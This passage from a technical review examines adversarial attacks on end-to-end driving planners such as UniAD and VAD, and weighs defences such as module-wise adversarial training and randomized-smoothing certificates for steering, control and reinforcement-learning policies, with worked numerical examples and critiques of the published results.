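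If the budget instead applies to brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, then 0.2 is 51 levels, which anyone could see. For a network that rescales images to unit standard deviation, a budget of 0.2 is typically about 11 levels.

The group's other results don't settle the matter. *RobustE2E* uses the same budget and describes its altered images as visually imperceptible, which fits a change of a fifth of a level and rules out 51 levels. But one fixed pattern with that budget made ST-P3 crash in simulation, and it's hard to believe that a fifth of a level could do that. The ℓ1 result is even harder to explain, because an ℓ1 budget limits the sum of all the changes, and six nuScenes images contain about 26 million numbers. A total change of 0.2 can't plausibly have cut UniAD's tracking score from 0.576 to 0.332, so the code probably measures the budget in some other way.

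A change of 0.2 is probably much larger for internal features than for images. Modules like UniAD's usually normalize their outputs to a standard deviation of about 1. A query of 256 such numbers has a length of about 16, and changing each number by 0.2 moves the query by 3.2, or 20% of its length. Brightness in ordinary photographs has a standard deviation of roughly 57 levels, and 0.2 levels is less than half a per cent of that. If both assumptions hold, MA²T trains the later modules against much stronger disturbances than the image network. That would also help explain why noise on the road-user queries hurt UniAD's plan more than noise on the images.

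### Could an attacker reach the features?

The features exist only in the memory of the car's processor, for a fraction of a second. An attacker who could overwrite them could also overwrite the planned path, which would be much simpler than computing adversarial noise for five interfaces. The only obvious reason to attack the features instead is to avoid detection, because a monitor that compares the path with the planner's own predictions might detect a replaced path but miss one that follows from falsified predictions.

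Speed is another obstacle. According to the figures in *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation*, UniAD processes about two sets of images a second and VAD about five. Ten rounds of the module-wise attack on UniAD would take at least five seconds on the same hardware, not counting gradient computation. A car at 10 m/s travels 50 m in that time. An attacker could use faster hardware elsewhere, but would have to send the images out and get the noise back in time for the next decision.

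The internal noise therefore makes more sense as a training method than as a threat model. It trains the planning module on bad input from the earlier modules, which fog or an unfamiliar vehicle could also cause. Zhang and colleagues report that MA²T also improved resilience to natural corruption. But the noise moves each feature in the most harmful direction, whether or not any real scene could produce the resulting combination of features. The planner may use some of its capacity to resist inputs it will never receive, which could partly explain the higher error on clean images.

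### One pattern for a whole drive in CARLA

Using one universal noise pattern for all images avoids the delay of computing new noise for each set. *UniAda* attacked three smaller driving models this way and caused steering errors 2.9° to 8.6° larger than the closest competing attack did.

*RobustE2E* computed such a pattern on nuScenes recordings and used it to attack ST-P3 in the CARLA simulator, on a short and a long route in three kinds of weather. The driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions, fell from 88.2 to 29.5. Route completion dropped from 100% to 65%, and time outside the lane rose from 12% to 27%. On one route the car swayed, veered left and hit an oncoming vehicle head-on.

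These results show that a pattern made from real recordings can still work in a simulator, but the test did not include a random pattern of the same size for comparison. ST-P3 was very sensitive to ordinary noise on nuScenes, so random noise might have done much of the same damage. *RobustE2E* also concludes that complete driving systems amplify a model's weaknesses, citing the JetBot robot car, which steered off course under a very weak FGSM attack. The robot ran a different, much simpler model, so the weakness may lie in that model and not in the complete system.

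Zhang and colleagues tested MA²T in CARLA against a universal perturbation. They conclude that MA²T made the planners more robust, but their paper reports the defended VAD's driving score under attack as 26.87 in one place and 35.39 in another. The 8.5-point gap is large enough to change how effective the defence appears.

They also give no score for the defended planners without an attack, so the defense's effect on ordinary driving is unknown. Scores reported elsewhere can't substitute, because they depend heavily on the route. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* reports that the undefended VAD scores 64.29 on short routes in one CARLA town and 30.31 on long routes in the same town. On the leaderboard for Bench2Drive's 220 routes, it scores 42.35, and a network that receives no camera images scores 18.05. If a defended VAD scores 35 under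 attack, the attack might have halved its score or barely lowered it.

The missing score matters especially for VAD because its path error on clean recordings rose by nearly half. The extra error could be harmless, such as a slightly different speed on an empty road, or it could be a tendency to drift out of the lane. Path error doesn't distinguish between the two, and Lechner's cars showed that an adversarially trained network can drive badly even when nobody is attacking it.

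A universal pattern is also a mild test for UniAD. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, it raised the path error by 0.22 m, while noise computed separately for each set of images raised it by 1.81 m. Good driving under a universal pattern is therefore weak evidence of robustness to the attacks that MA²T trained on, although a universal pattern is the easiest attack to carry out.

### Later work on the same planners

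Research on UniAD and VAD since 2024 has focused more on difficult traffic than on altered images. *Challenger* (2025) generates realistic videos of another car driving aggressively and includes a manual review of some planner failures. Sometimes UniAD didn't predict that a car would cut in or block its path. In other cases it predicted the other car's movement reasonably well but still planned a path into that car.

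The two kinds of failure need different training. Noise between modules may help with the first kind, since the planning module learns to allow for wrong predictions. It might make the second kind worse, because a planning module that has learned to rely less on predictions will also use them less when they are right. Nobody appears to have tested this on a planner trained with MA²T.

*Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tested UniAD and VAD on a closed-loop platform that produces realistic images. Both drove well in ordinary traffic, but their performance dropped markedly when surrounding cars behaved adversarially. In one example, UniAD began to steer away from the other car but still hit it, while VAD did not try to avoid it. These crashes happened without a pixel attack, so a defence that restored the planners' normal behaviour under noise would not prevent them.

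*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (October 2026) adds components to a planner that score possible speeds by their risk of causing a collision or running a red light or stop sign. The controller then chooses from the speeds that score as safe. On Bench2Drive, UniAD's score rose by 46.7 points for emergency braking and 31.1 for overtaking, while VAD's score for obeying traffic signs rose from 19.15 to 67.89. UniAD's overall driving score reached 74.29, though it still completed only 49% of routes successfully.

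This could become a defence against adversarial noise if the scores stayed reliable when the planned path didn't. That seems doubtful if the scores depend on the same images as the path, since an attacker could add the scores to the attack's loss and make a dangerous speed look safe. The test-time adaptation described earlier has a similar gap because it was tested on random noise, which doesn't respond to the defence as an attacker would.

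## Randomized smoothing of a steering prediction

Nearly all the results so far depend on which attacks the researchers tried, and a stronger attack could overturn them. Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee that holds for every attack up to a certain size. The car makes many copies of each camera image, adds different random noise to each, runs the steering network on all of them, and steers by the mean or median of the outputs. Nobody appears to have published such a guarantee for a network that steers on a road, but theory and results on similar tasks suggest how strong it would be and how much computation it would take. In a fairly favourable example, the guarantee covers only changes of less than half a grey level per pixel, and the car has to run its network thousands of times per frame.

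### Counting votes

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard guarantee for classifiers. Their smoothed classifier returns the class that the original network picks most often when the image carries Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. If the top class gets a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up a share $p_B$, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

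$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the result. $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$, for example, is 1.28.

Suppose a network chooses between left and right, $\sigma$ is 0.25 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, and the network classifies 90% of the noisy copies as left. The certified radius $R$ is then 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. The noisy copies form a round cloud centred on the image, and an attack shifts the whole cloud. The network most vulnerable to that shift has a flat boundary at right angles to it, with exactly 90% of the original cloud on the "left" side. That boundary lies 0.32 from the centre, so a shift of 0.32 produces a tie. Any other network with the same 90% vote needs at least as large a shift to reach a tie. The proof assumes nothing else about the network, so it applies to networks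 of any size or design.

A steering network outputs a continuous angle, so no single value wins a majority vote across noisy copies of an image. One copy might give 1.02° and another 0.97°. Sorting the angles into classes such as left, straight and right would bring back the arbitrary boundaries that concerned Chernikova and colleagues.

### Why the mean gives a weak guarantee

The obvious replacement for the vote is the mean, but a single extreme output can move the mean a long way, whereas a single vote out of 2,000 hardly matters. To guarantee anything about the mean from its value alone, the developer has to assume that the outputs lie between some limits $l$ and $u$. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, give the resulting upper bound on the smoothed prediction $g$ under a perturbation $\delta$:

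$$g(x+\delta)\le l+(u-l)\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(\frac{g(x)-l}{u-l}\Big)+\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

The lower bound has a minus sign before the last term. For a steering range of −30° to 30°, a mean prediction of 0° and $\sigma=0.25$, a perturbation of norm 0.1 could move the mean by up to 9.3°. The bound would be the same if the predictions for all the noisy copies were 0°, because it uses only their mean. It is also loosest in the middle of the range, which corresponds to steering straight ahead, as a car does most of the time.

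Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) tightened this kind of bound in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* by using the whole distribution of outputs. If 2,000 noisy copies all gave exactly 0°, their method would reduce the possible shift from 9.3° to just under 3°, with 99.9% confidence. The remaining shift comes mostly from the cautious general inequality they use to estimate the distribution, which allows up to 4.4% of outputs to be extreme. An exact binomial limit in this case would allow about 0.35% at the same confidence.

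The mean can also be the wrong command. If the policy steers 10° left around an obstacle for 52% of the noisy copies and 10° right for the other 48%, the mean is 0.4° left, almost straight at the obstacle.

### The median and its percentiles

Chiang and colleagues use the median instead. It ignores how extreme the outliers are, and it always equals one of the network's own outputs (or, for an even number of copies, can be chosen to). In the obstacle example it would be 10° to the left. The method works as follows:

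1. Make noisy copies of the image, run the network on each one and sort the outputs.
2. Return the median.
3. For a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, read off the percentiles $\Phi(-\epsilon/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(\epsilon/\sigma)$ of the sorted outputs.

No perturbation within the budget can move the median outside those two percentiles. The proof turns the continuous output into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the angle is below 2°. Cohen's argument limits how much shifting the noise distribution can change the share of noisy copies for which the answer is yes. Applying that limit to every possible angle bounds the median.

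With $\sigma=0.25$ and a budget of 0.1, the limits are the 34th and 66th percentiles. If the outputs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2°, the median can move by at most 0.8°, compared with 9.3° for the simple bound on the mean. The guarantee applies to the smoothed prediction, which the car uses. If the car computes the percentiles from an attacked image, the median for the clean image must also lie between them.

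This certificate also holds with a finite number of copies. Chiang and colleagues use a binomial formula to pick slightly more extreme outputs from the sorted list, so that the limits hold with a stated confidence, 99.999% in their experiments. The formula works for a distribution of any shape.

The obstacle example is still dangerous with the median, because a perturbation of norm 0.013 could turn the 52% majority into a minority and swing the command from 10° left to 10° right. The certificate would at least reveal this, because the two percentiles would lie on opposite sides of the obstacle.

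### Acceptance regions

Another approach lets the developer decide in advance which outputs are acceptable. Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *RS-Reg*, define an acceptance region around the correct output, such as every angle within 5° of it. If a share $p_A$ of the noisy outputs falls inside, then under any perturbation of norm up to

$$R=\sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(P)\big)$$

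a noisy output still falls inside with probability at least $P$, which the developer chooses. This covers a single run of the original network on a noisy image, before any averaging. With $P=0.9$ and ten decisions a second, it would allow one unacceptable angle a second on average.

Averaging should help, but it again requires bounds on the output. RS-Reg gives a guarantee for the mean under these bounds. When the bounds are loose, the certified radius can be smaller than for a single run.

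A trimmed mean gives a guarantee without limits on the output. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues (2024) sort the outputs, discard a share α at each end and average the rest. With α = 0 this is the ordinary mean, and as α approaches one half it becomes the median. If no more than a share α of the outputs are unacceptable, trimming removes them all, so the mean of the rest is acceptable. For example, if each of 50 noisy outputs is acceptable with probability 0.9 and α = 0.2, the trimmed mean is acceptable with probability at least 0.99. Without trimming or limits on the output, the mean is guaranteed to be acceptable only if all 50 outputs are, which has a probability of about 0.5%.

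Both methods have a problem with where to centre the acceptance region. The definition centres it on the correct output, which a moving car doesn't know. The α-smoothing paper also describes the region as centred on the original network's prediction, which the car can compute but doesn't steer by. Suppose the original network predicts 3° on the clean image, but its outputs on noisy copies are centred near 0° with a spread of 2°. An acceptance region of 5° on either side of 3° runs from −2° to 8° and contains only 84% of those outputs. With enough copies and nearly full trimming, centring the region on 3° instead of 0° reduces the radius from 0.56 to 0.25, even though the smoothed prediction is just as stable. The original network's prediction is also the easiest number for an attacker to change.

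### Variance and gradient

Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, centre their guarantee on the smoothed mean $g$. Here $\epsilon$ stands for the output tolerance, not the attacker's budget, and $C$ for the variance of the noisy outputs. Their simplest result is that $g$ moves by less than $\epsilon$ for every perturbation of norm below

$$R=\sigma\sqrt{\log\!\Big(1+\frac{\epsilon^2}{C}\Big)}.$$

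The derivation starts from the worst network that could produce the observed variance. Its output is nearly constant for most noise samples but becomes extreme when the noise is large in the direction of the attack. An attack of norm $R$ moves the mean output of that network by $\sqrt{C(e^{R^2/\sigma^2}-1)}$, and setting this shift equal to $\epsilon$ gives the formula.

For a steering network with $\sigma=0.25$, an output spread of 2° ($C=4$) and a tolerance of 5°, $\epsilon^2/C$ is 6.25 and the radius is $R=0.25\sqrt{\log 7.25}$, or about 0.35. A tolerance of 5° is generous, because a constant error of 3° pushed the car out of its lane in the earlier example. A tolerance of 1° gives a radius of 0.12.

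The variance doesn't distinguish a network that responds to one pattern in the image from one whose outputs merely scatter. Zhang and Frank therefore add $\|G\|$, the length of the smoothed prediction's gradient, which measures how fast that prediction changes in its most sensitive direction. The largest possible shift becomes

$$\Delta(R)=\sqrt{C-\sigma^2\|G\|^2}\,\sqrt{e^{R^2/\sigma^2}-1-R^2/\sigma^2}+R\,\|G\|,$$

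and the certified radius is the value of $R$ at which this reaches the tolerance. Only the gradient's length is needed, which takes far fewer noisy copies to estimate than all its components.

If the smoothed prediction is locally flat ($G=0$), using the gradient raises the radius from 0.12 to 0.20 for a 1° tolerance, but only from 0.35 to 0.38 for a 5° tolerance. If the network is linear, the gradient accounts for all the variance, so the square root on the left is zero and the formula gives the exact radius of 0.625 for the 5° tolerance.

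The next table applies each method to the same example, assuming that the noisy outputs are normally distributed around the clean prediction and that there are enough copies to measure this distribution accurately.

| Method | Guarantee is centred on | Radius for a 5° tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, with limits of ±30° only | Smoothed prediction | 0.05 |
| Median with percentiles | Smoothed prediction | 0.63 |
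| RS-Reg, single noisy run, P = 0.9 | Correct output or original prediction | 0.24 |
| α-smoothing, 2,000 copies, α = 0.49, P = 0.9 | Correct output or original prediction | 0.55 |
| Variance only | Smoothed prediction | 0.35 |
| Variance and gradient | Smoothed prediction | 0.35–0.63 |

The median does well here because its percentile bounds reflect how few extreme outputs a normal distribution has, while the variance formula has to allow for any distribution with the same spread. Chiang's percentile bounds work directly on continuous outputs, although Zhang and Frank describe the method as dividing the output into discrete values and leave it out of their main experiments.

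### Less than half a grey level

A colour image of 66 by 200 pixels, the input size of Nvidia's DAVE-2, contains 39,600 numbers. If the attacker changes all of them equally, a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.35 allows each to change by 0.35/√39,600, or 0.0018, which is 0.45 of a grey level on the 0 to 255 scale. An ordinary ℓ∞ attack that changes each number by 8 levels has an ℓ2 norm of 6.2, about 18 times the certified radius.

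Rounding to whole levels might remove a change of 0.45, but an attacker could still change about 8,000 of the numbers by one level each and stay within the radius.

This guarantee requires noise far larger than the perturbations it covers. A standard deviation of 0.25 is 64 grey levels, and the noise over the whole image typically has a norm of about 50, or 140 times the certified radius.

Higher resolution may help somewhat. Cohen and colleagues point out that a larger image can take more noise per pixel and stay recognizable, because neighbouring pixels show the same object. This allows a larger $\sigma$, which gives a larger ℓ2 radius. But an attacker can also change more pixels, so the guarantee per pixel may not improve.

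### Results on rotated digits and faces

The closest published test to steering is probably Zhang and Frank's work on rotated handwritten digits, where a network predicts the angle of rotation from a 784-pixel image. They used 100 test images and allowed the prediction to move by 10°. Their best version, which uses the gradient, the mean output and the known limits of the angle, reached a mean certified radius of 0.210, compared with 0.090 for the same method without the gradient and 0.120 for α-smoothing.

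The next table gives certified accuracy, the percentage of images on which the prediction is within 10° of the truth and the certified radius is at least the value shown.

| Radius | With gradient | Without gradient | α-smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 81% | 80% |
| 0.10 | 95% | 57% | 65% |
| 0.15 | 95% | 2% | 39% |
| 0.20 | 54% | 1% | 7% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 1% | 0% |

Much of the gradient version's advantage comes from using more noise. It did best at $\sigma=0.75$, while the other two did best at 0.06. At $\sigma=0.5$ and above, α-smoothing certified nothing, because too few noisy outputs fell inside the acceptance region. A perturbation at a radius of 0.210, spread evenly over the image, changes each pixel by about 1.9 grey levels on a digit image but only 0.27 on the steering image.

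Zhang and Frank's comparison is slightly uneven because the "success probability", which they set to 0.9 for both methods, means something different in each. For α-smoothing it is the probability that the output is acceptable, while for their own method it is the confidence in the estimated variance and gradient. A stricter setting would reduce both radii, though not necessarily by the same amount.

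They also tested a network that estimates a person's age from a photograph, with a tolerance of six years. The mean radius was 2.15, compared with 0.82 for α-smoothing, which certified nothing on 59 of the 100 images. However, α-smoothing gave the larger radius on another 24 images.

The large radius of 2.15 was obtained with noise whose standard deviation was three quarters of the brightness range. That much noise obscures most of the face, so the network may predict similar ages for everyone. Because a constant output has an infinite certified radius, the radii need to be read together with the smoothed network's accuracy, as in the table for digits.

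### How far to trust the radius

Zhang and Frank use asymptotic confidence intervals, which become exact only as the number of noisy copies grows without limit. They consider the approximation highly accurate from about 10,000 copies, but used 5,000 for the face images. Exact intervals exist at any sample size for the median and for the share of acceptable outputs.

To check the certificates, they ran PGD on the 100 digit images at $\sigma=0.5$. On two images, PGD found a perturbation inside the certified radius that moved the prediction too far, in one case at 39% of that radius. They attribute this to estimation error, and two failures in 100 is consistent with their 95% confidence level. But if a car made ten decisions a second, false certificates on 2% of frames would occur every five seconds on average.

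The certificates were too conservative on most images. The smallest damaging perturbation PGD found was on average 3.4 times the certified radius. The true radius lies between the two, since a better attack might find a smaller perturbation. The average covers 82 images and excludes the 18 on which PGD found nothing up to a norm of 5, so PGD's results would show a wider gap if all the images were included. If the steering radius were also 3.4 times too small, the true radius would be 1.2, or 1.5 grey levels per pixel, which is still far below the 8 levels of an ordinary attack.

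### The nearest tests to driving

Zhang and Frank give steering angles as an example of an output with natural limits, but they didn't test a steering network. The α-smoothing paper has the experiment closest to a car's own sensors, in which DSAC* estimates a camera's position from a photograph of a street or courtyard. In one scene, Great Court in Cambridge, the acceptance region was 5 m, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, and $P$ was 0.8. Trimming reduced the certified median error at every perturbation size tested, but some images, including poorly lit and partly blocked views, got no positive radius.

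This test estimated the share of acceptable outputs from 100 noisy copies, with only 75% confidence. Even if all 100 outputs were acceptable, these settings would limit the certified radius in Great Court to about 0.09. Spread over an image of 480 by 854 pixels, that is roughly a fiftieth of a grey level per pixel, assuming that pixel values run from 0 to 1.

An older method, from *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving* (2019), certifies a driving network without smoothing. It applies to *direct perception* networks, which estimate quantities that a driving system needs instead of outputting a steering command. The method trains the network so that its output provably stays near the correct value whenever the features at a chosen layer are close to those of a training image. The guarantee holds only if the method's training loss reaches zero, and it doesn't establish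 how small a change in the pixels must be to keep the features that close.

*Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024) smooths predictions of where pedestrians will walk, and *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) feeds smoothed estimates to a controller.

### What noise does to a lane marking

A lane marking 30 grey levels brighter than the road is easy to see in a clean image, but noise of 64 levels makes each of its pixels unreliable. If the marking covers 50 pixels, a network can average over them and reduce the noise to about 9 levels, so the line still stands out. A distant marking that covers four pixels is lost, because averaging only reduces the noise to 32 levels. Smoothing therefore tends to remove detail about the road further ahead, even when there is no attack.

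Classifiers also lose accuracy as the noise increases. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed network classified 67% of clean images correctly at $\sigma=0.25$, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0. The network at $\sigma=1.0$ could certify larger radii, but only 12% of its predictions were both correct and certified at a radius of 3.

These networks were trained on noisy images. The mathematical guarantee doesn't require this, and *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) lists the lack of retraining as an advantage of smoothing a regression model. But the guarantee is of little use if the network predicts poorly on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes that smoothing in practice relies on training with noise, which takes more computation and lowers accuracy on clean images.

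The alternative is to put a denoiser, a second network that removes the noise, in front of the original one. The guarantee still holds, because it treats the two networks as a single function. Chiang and colleagues did this with YOLOv3, which finds objects in photographs. They measured average precision, which combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are correct:

| Version of YOLOv3 | Clean images | Guaranteed for ℓ2 changes below 0.36 |
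|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | None |
| Smoothed, without a denoiser | 9.5% | 0.4% |
| Smoothed, with a denoiser | 32.0% | 4.2% |

The denoiser more than tripled the smoothed detector's performance on clean images, but that was still a third lower than without smoothing. Starting with a better detector didn't help, since two that beat YOLOv3 on clean images before smoothing did worse than it afterwards.

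As with digits, the guarantee probably understates the true robustness. One attack within the radius reduced the share of objects found by only 1.1 percentage points. But the attack estimated each gradient from just five noisy copies, so it may have been weak.

A denoiser trained for the task may do better than a general one. *Stochastic BIQA* (Shumitskaya, Pautov and colleagues, 2024) smooths networks that score the visual quality of photographs. It trains a denoiser to restore the clean pixels, leave the network's score unchanged and keep images in the right order of quality. The first two goals would also suit steering, where the denoiser would have to restore the lane markings well enough for the network to output its usual steering angle.

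### Thousands of runs per frame

Chiang et al. and Shumitskaya et al. both used 2,000 noisy copies of each image. At ten frames a second, a car would have to run its network 20,000 times a second to do the same. Zhang and Frank consider their intervals accurate at 10,000 copies, which would require 100,000 runs a second. A small steering network might manage 20,000 runs a second on a fast graphics processor, which can process many copies together. UniAD handles about two sets of images a second, so it would need nearly 17 minutes to process 2,000 copies of one set.

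The denoiser runs on every copy too. Shumitskaya and colleagues chose a small one because the larger ones they tried were 10 to 100 times slower and hardly better.

Steering requires far fewer noisy copies than a certificate does, and the Cambridge test used only ten per smoothed prediction. With so few copies, the steering command varies randomly from frame to frame. If single outputs have a spread of 2°, the mean of ten has a spread of about 0.6° and the mean of 100 has a spread of 0.2°. The car's momentum would even out much of this jitter, but a passenger might feel the rest.

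Developers could also compute certificates in advance on recorded frames and use only a few noisy copies of each frame on the road. They would learn how stable the network usually is, but would have no guarantee for each image the camera captures while driving.

### Why a printed patch falls outside the radius

An ℓ2 certificate applies only when the total change to the image is within the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a radius of 1.0, which covers changing one pixel by 255 levels or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. A printed patch makes large changes to a small number of pixels. In the steering example, changing just one pixel by half the brightness range in all three colours has a norm of 0.87, two and a half times the certified radius of 0.35.

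A 10-by-10-pixel patch covers less than 1% of the 66-by-200 image. If it changes every colour value by half the range, the norm of the change is 8.7, about 25 times the certified radius. Certifying a change that large with the same output spread and tolerance would require noise with a standard deviation of about six times the full brightness range, which would hide the road completely.

The car can't rely on a small radius as a warning either. With a patch in view, all the noisy copies contain the patch, and the network may predict nearly the same wrong angle for each. The certified radius would then be large, and correctly so, because no small further change to that image would alter the steering much. The certificate doesn't cover what the network would have done without the patch.

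Chiang and colleagues left patches to future work, and Kumar and colleagues note that guarantees against patches come from a different, derandomized version of smoothing. The ℓ2 certificate does suit an attacker who can add faint noise to the camera's images from inside the car's software, but at half a grey level it covers only the weakest attacks.

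## Guarantees that cover a whole drive

A certificate that bounds one steering output doesn't bound how far the car drifts over a drive. Suppose an attack can shift the steering by at most 1° on any frame. A constant 1° shift puts a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 m, travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), on a curve with a radius of 155 m. If nothing corrects it, the car is 1.3 m off its line after one second, 5.1 m after two and 11.5 m after three. With 0.85 m to spare on each side, it leaves its lane after 0.8 seconds.

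Under a constant push, a policy that steers back by 2° for every metre of offset, as in the earlier example, would let the car settle only 0.5 m to the side. But if the car sways after a disturbance, with each swing half as large as the one before, an attacker can do more by reversing the error in time with the swings. The offset can then build up to 0.5 × (1 + 2(½ + ¼ + …)) = 1.5 m.

The steering certificate gives neither of these offsets. It compares an attacked image with a clean one from the same position, so it doesn't show that the policy steers well when the car is 0.5 m off centre. A guarantee for the whole drive also needs a model of the car, either as equations or a simulator.

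### Reading the road's grip from an image

In *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations*, a neural network estimates cornering stiffness from a camera image, and a conventional controller then sets the steering and the top speed. Cornering stiffness is the sideways force a tyre produces per unit of slip angle. It ranges from about 20,000 N/rad on snow to 120,000 N/rad on a dry road.

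Turning the front wheels of a 1,500 kg car by 1° produces an initial sideways acceleration of about 2.3 m/s² at a dry-road stiffness of 100,000 N/rad, but only 0.7 m/s² at a snow stiffness of 30,000 N/rad. A controller that assumes a dry road when the car is on snow therefore overestimates the sideways force by a factor of more than three.

One version of the system classifies the weather or road surface, and each class has its own stiffness range. Some mistakes are harmless, so the paper gives each class a "safe set" of acceptable answers. The safe set for light rain is light rain, heavy rain and snow, because mistaking light rain for either of the other two only makes the car more cautious. The certified radius then depends on the most common *unsafe* answer instead of the runner-up. Suppose 60% of the noisy copies are classified as light rain, 25% as heavy rain, 12% as snow and 3% as sunny.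 With noise of 0.25, the ordinary radius is 0.12 and the safe-set radius is 0.27.

The other version estimates stiffness directly and uses median smoothing, which takes the range from the percentiles of the noisy outputs. The paper widens this range to allow for the network's ordinary error.

The controller uses a method called ℒ1 adaptive control (the name refers to a norm in its stability proof, not to an attack budget):

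1. Choose a nominal stiffness inside the range.
2. Find the highest speed at which a stability condition holds for every stiffness in the range.
3. While driving, predict the car's motion from the nominal stiffness and compare it with the measured motion.
4. Treat the difference as the effect of a wrong stiffness and steer to cancel it, with a filter that limits how fast the steering reacts.

A wider range generally means a lower speed, and in the extreme case the car stops. By the theorem, the car's deviation from its ideal motion then always stays below some constant. However, the paper doesn't calculate this constant in metres for its test car, so the theorem alone doesn't establish that the car stays in its lane.

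### Two gaps between the image and the controller

The controller's proof requires the range to contain the true stiffness, and the safe sets don't ensure this. If the network mistakes light rain (60,000–80,000 N/rad) for snow (20,000–40,000 N/rad), the mistake counts as safe, but the range excludes the true stiffness. The car would slow down, which is probably fine, but the theorem no longer applies. One fix is to widen the range for "snow" to cover every road the network may safely mistake for snow.

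The median version has a similar problem. Its theorem computes the range from the clean image, which a car under attack doesn't have. Suppose the true stiffness is 50,000, the clean median is 58,000 and the network's ordinary error is at most 10,000. An attack moves the median to 70,000, with percentiles at 58,000 and 82,000. On each side, the paper's formula uses the larger of the distance to the percentile (12,000) and the ordinary error (10,000), which gives 58,000–82,000 and excludes the true value. Adding the two margins gives 48,000–92,000, which includes it.

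### Instability under attack

The tests combined images with a mathematical model of the car, so no car drove, even in simulation. The images came from the CARLA simulator and from the real recordings in the RTK and RobotCar datasets. The attacker used PGD to make the road look grippier than it was. The table gives the paper's instability score, which has no stated unit and was zero for every system before the attack. For the smoothed classifier, the table shows the best result from three noise levels.

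| System under attack | CARLA | RTK | RobotCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 200 | 37.5 | 61.5 |
| Smoothed classifier | 6.4 | 19.0 | 6.8 |
| Direct estimate | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Smoothed direct estimate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Smoothing helped in every case, and with the direct estimate it removed the instability at all three noise levels. It also reduced speed by at most about 1% compared with the same system without smoothing or an attack. But the direct-estimate systems were slow to begin with. Their top speed was about 16, presumably in m/s, compared with 28 to 29 for the classifiers, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

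The smoothed classifier's remaining instability may come from attacks outside the certified radius. The paper gives the attack size as 255 without stating the scale. If that is an ℓ2 norm on pixels from 0 to 255, it equals 1.0 on pixels from 0 to 1, which exceeds the certified radius of about 0.6 at the lowest noise level. But some instability remained even at the highest noise level, where the radius was about 2.

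Long drives are also harder to guarantee because each range is correct only with high probability. At ten frames a second and 99.9% confidence per frame, about 36 ranges an hour could be wrong. The attacker also can't alter the lane position and heading measurements that the controller needs, but in an end-to-end policy those would come from the same camera image.

### Certifying each action

Reinforcement learning offers a route that needs no equations for the car. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certified policies that estimate the value of every available action and take the best one. To smooth such a policy, they average each action's value over many noisy copies of the observation. If the possible values run from $V_{\min}$ to $V_{\max}$, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the top two averages rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the choice can't change under any perturbation with an ℓ2 norm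 below

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\big).$$

This is Cohen's formula with values in place of votes. For rescaled values of 0.8 and 0.6 and noise of 0.1, the radius is 0.03.

If every action in a drive has a certified radius larger than the attacker's budget, the attack cannot change the drive. But a single uncertified action voids this guarantee, even if it was a harmless lane change on an empty road. Certifying every action is therefore stricter than necessary. A bound on the total reward is less strict because it allows some actions to change.

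### Certifying the total reward

Wu and colleagues propose two main ways to bound the total reward. The first is a search from a given state. It uses the certified radii to rule out actions that no attack within the budget could provoke, follows all the others and reports the lowest total. Because the radii are conservative, the search may include some actions that no such attack could provoke, so the true worst case may be better than the reported minimum. The method assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, which isn't true of human traffic. The number of possible action sequences also grows quickly with the number of steps. Five actions and ten steps can produce nearly ten million sequences, and some searches took four to five days.

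The second treats all the observations in a drive as one long input. A budget of $\epsilon$ at each of $H$ steps has a total ℓ2 norm of at most $\epsilon\sqrt H$, so the median reward under attack is at least the percentile

$$\Phi\big(-\epsilon\sqrt H/\sigma\big)$$

of the rewards without an attack. For 30 steps and a budget of a tenth of the noise, this is the 29th percentile. The bound weakens as the drive gets longer. With 10,000 simulated drives to estimate the percentiles, it runs out after roughly 1,200 steps, or two minutes at ten decisions a second.

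### Thirty steps on a simulated motorway

Wu and colleagues tested nine training methods in a motorway simulator called Highway. The policy sees the positions and speeds of its own car and the four nearest others, and chooses whether to move left, move right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. A drive lasts at most 30 steps, and the exhaustive search covered only ten. They used 10,000 noisy samples for each certificate, with noise levels from 0.005 to 1.0.

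These results are reported as curves, without a table of certified rewards. CARRL, an older method than the left-turn defence of the same name, had the best certificates at low noise. At high noise, RadialRL, which trains against an upper bound on the loss under attack, had the highest guaranteed reward. The penalty from SA-PPO, adapted to this kind of policy, kept actions stable over the widest range of noise levels. No PGD attack pushed the reward below its guaranteed minimum, but for CARRL and RadialRL at high noise the reward under attack stayed clearly above that minimum, so either the attack was weak or the guarantee was loose.

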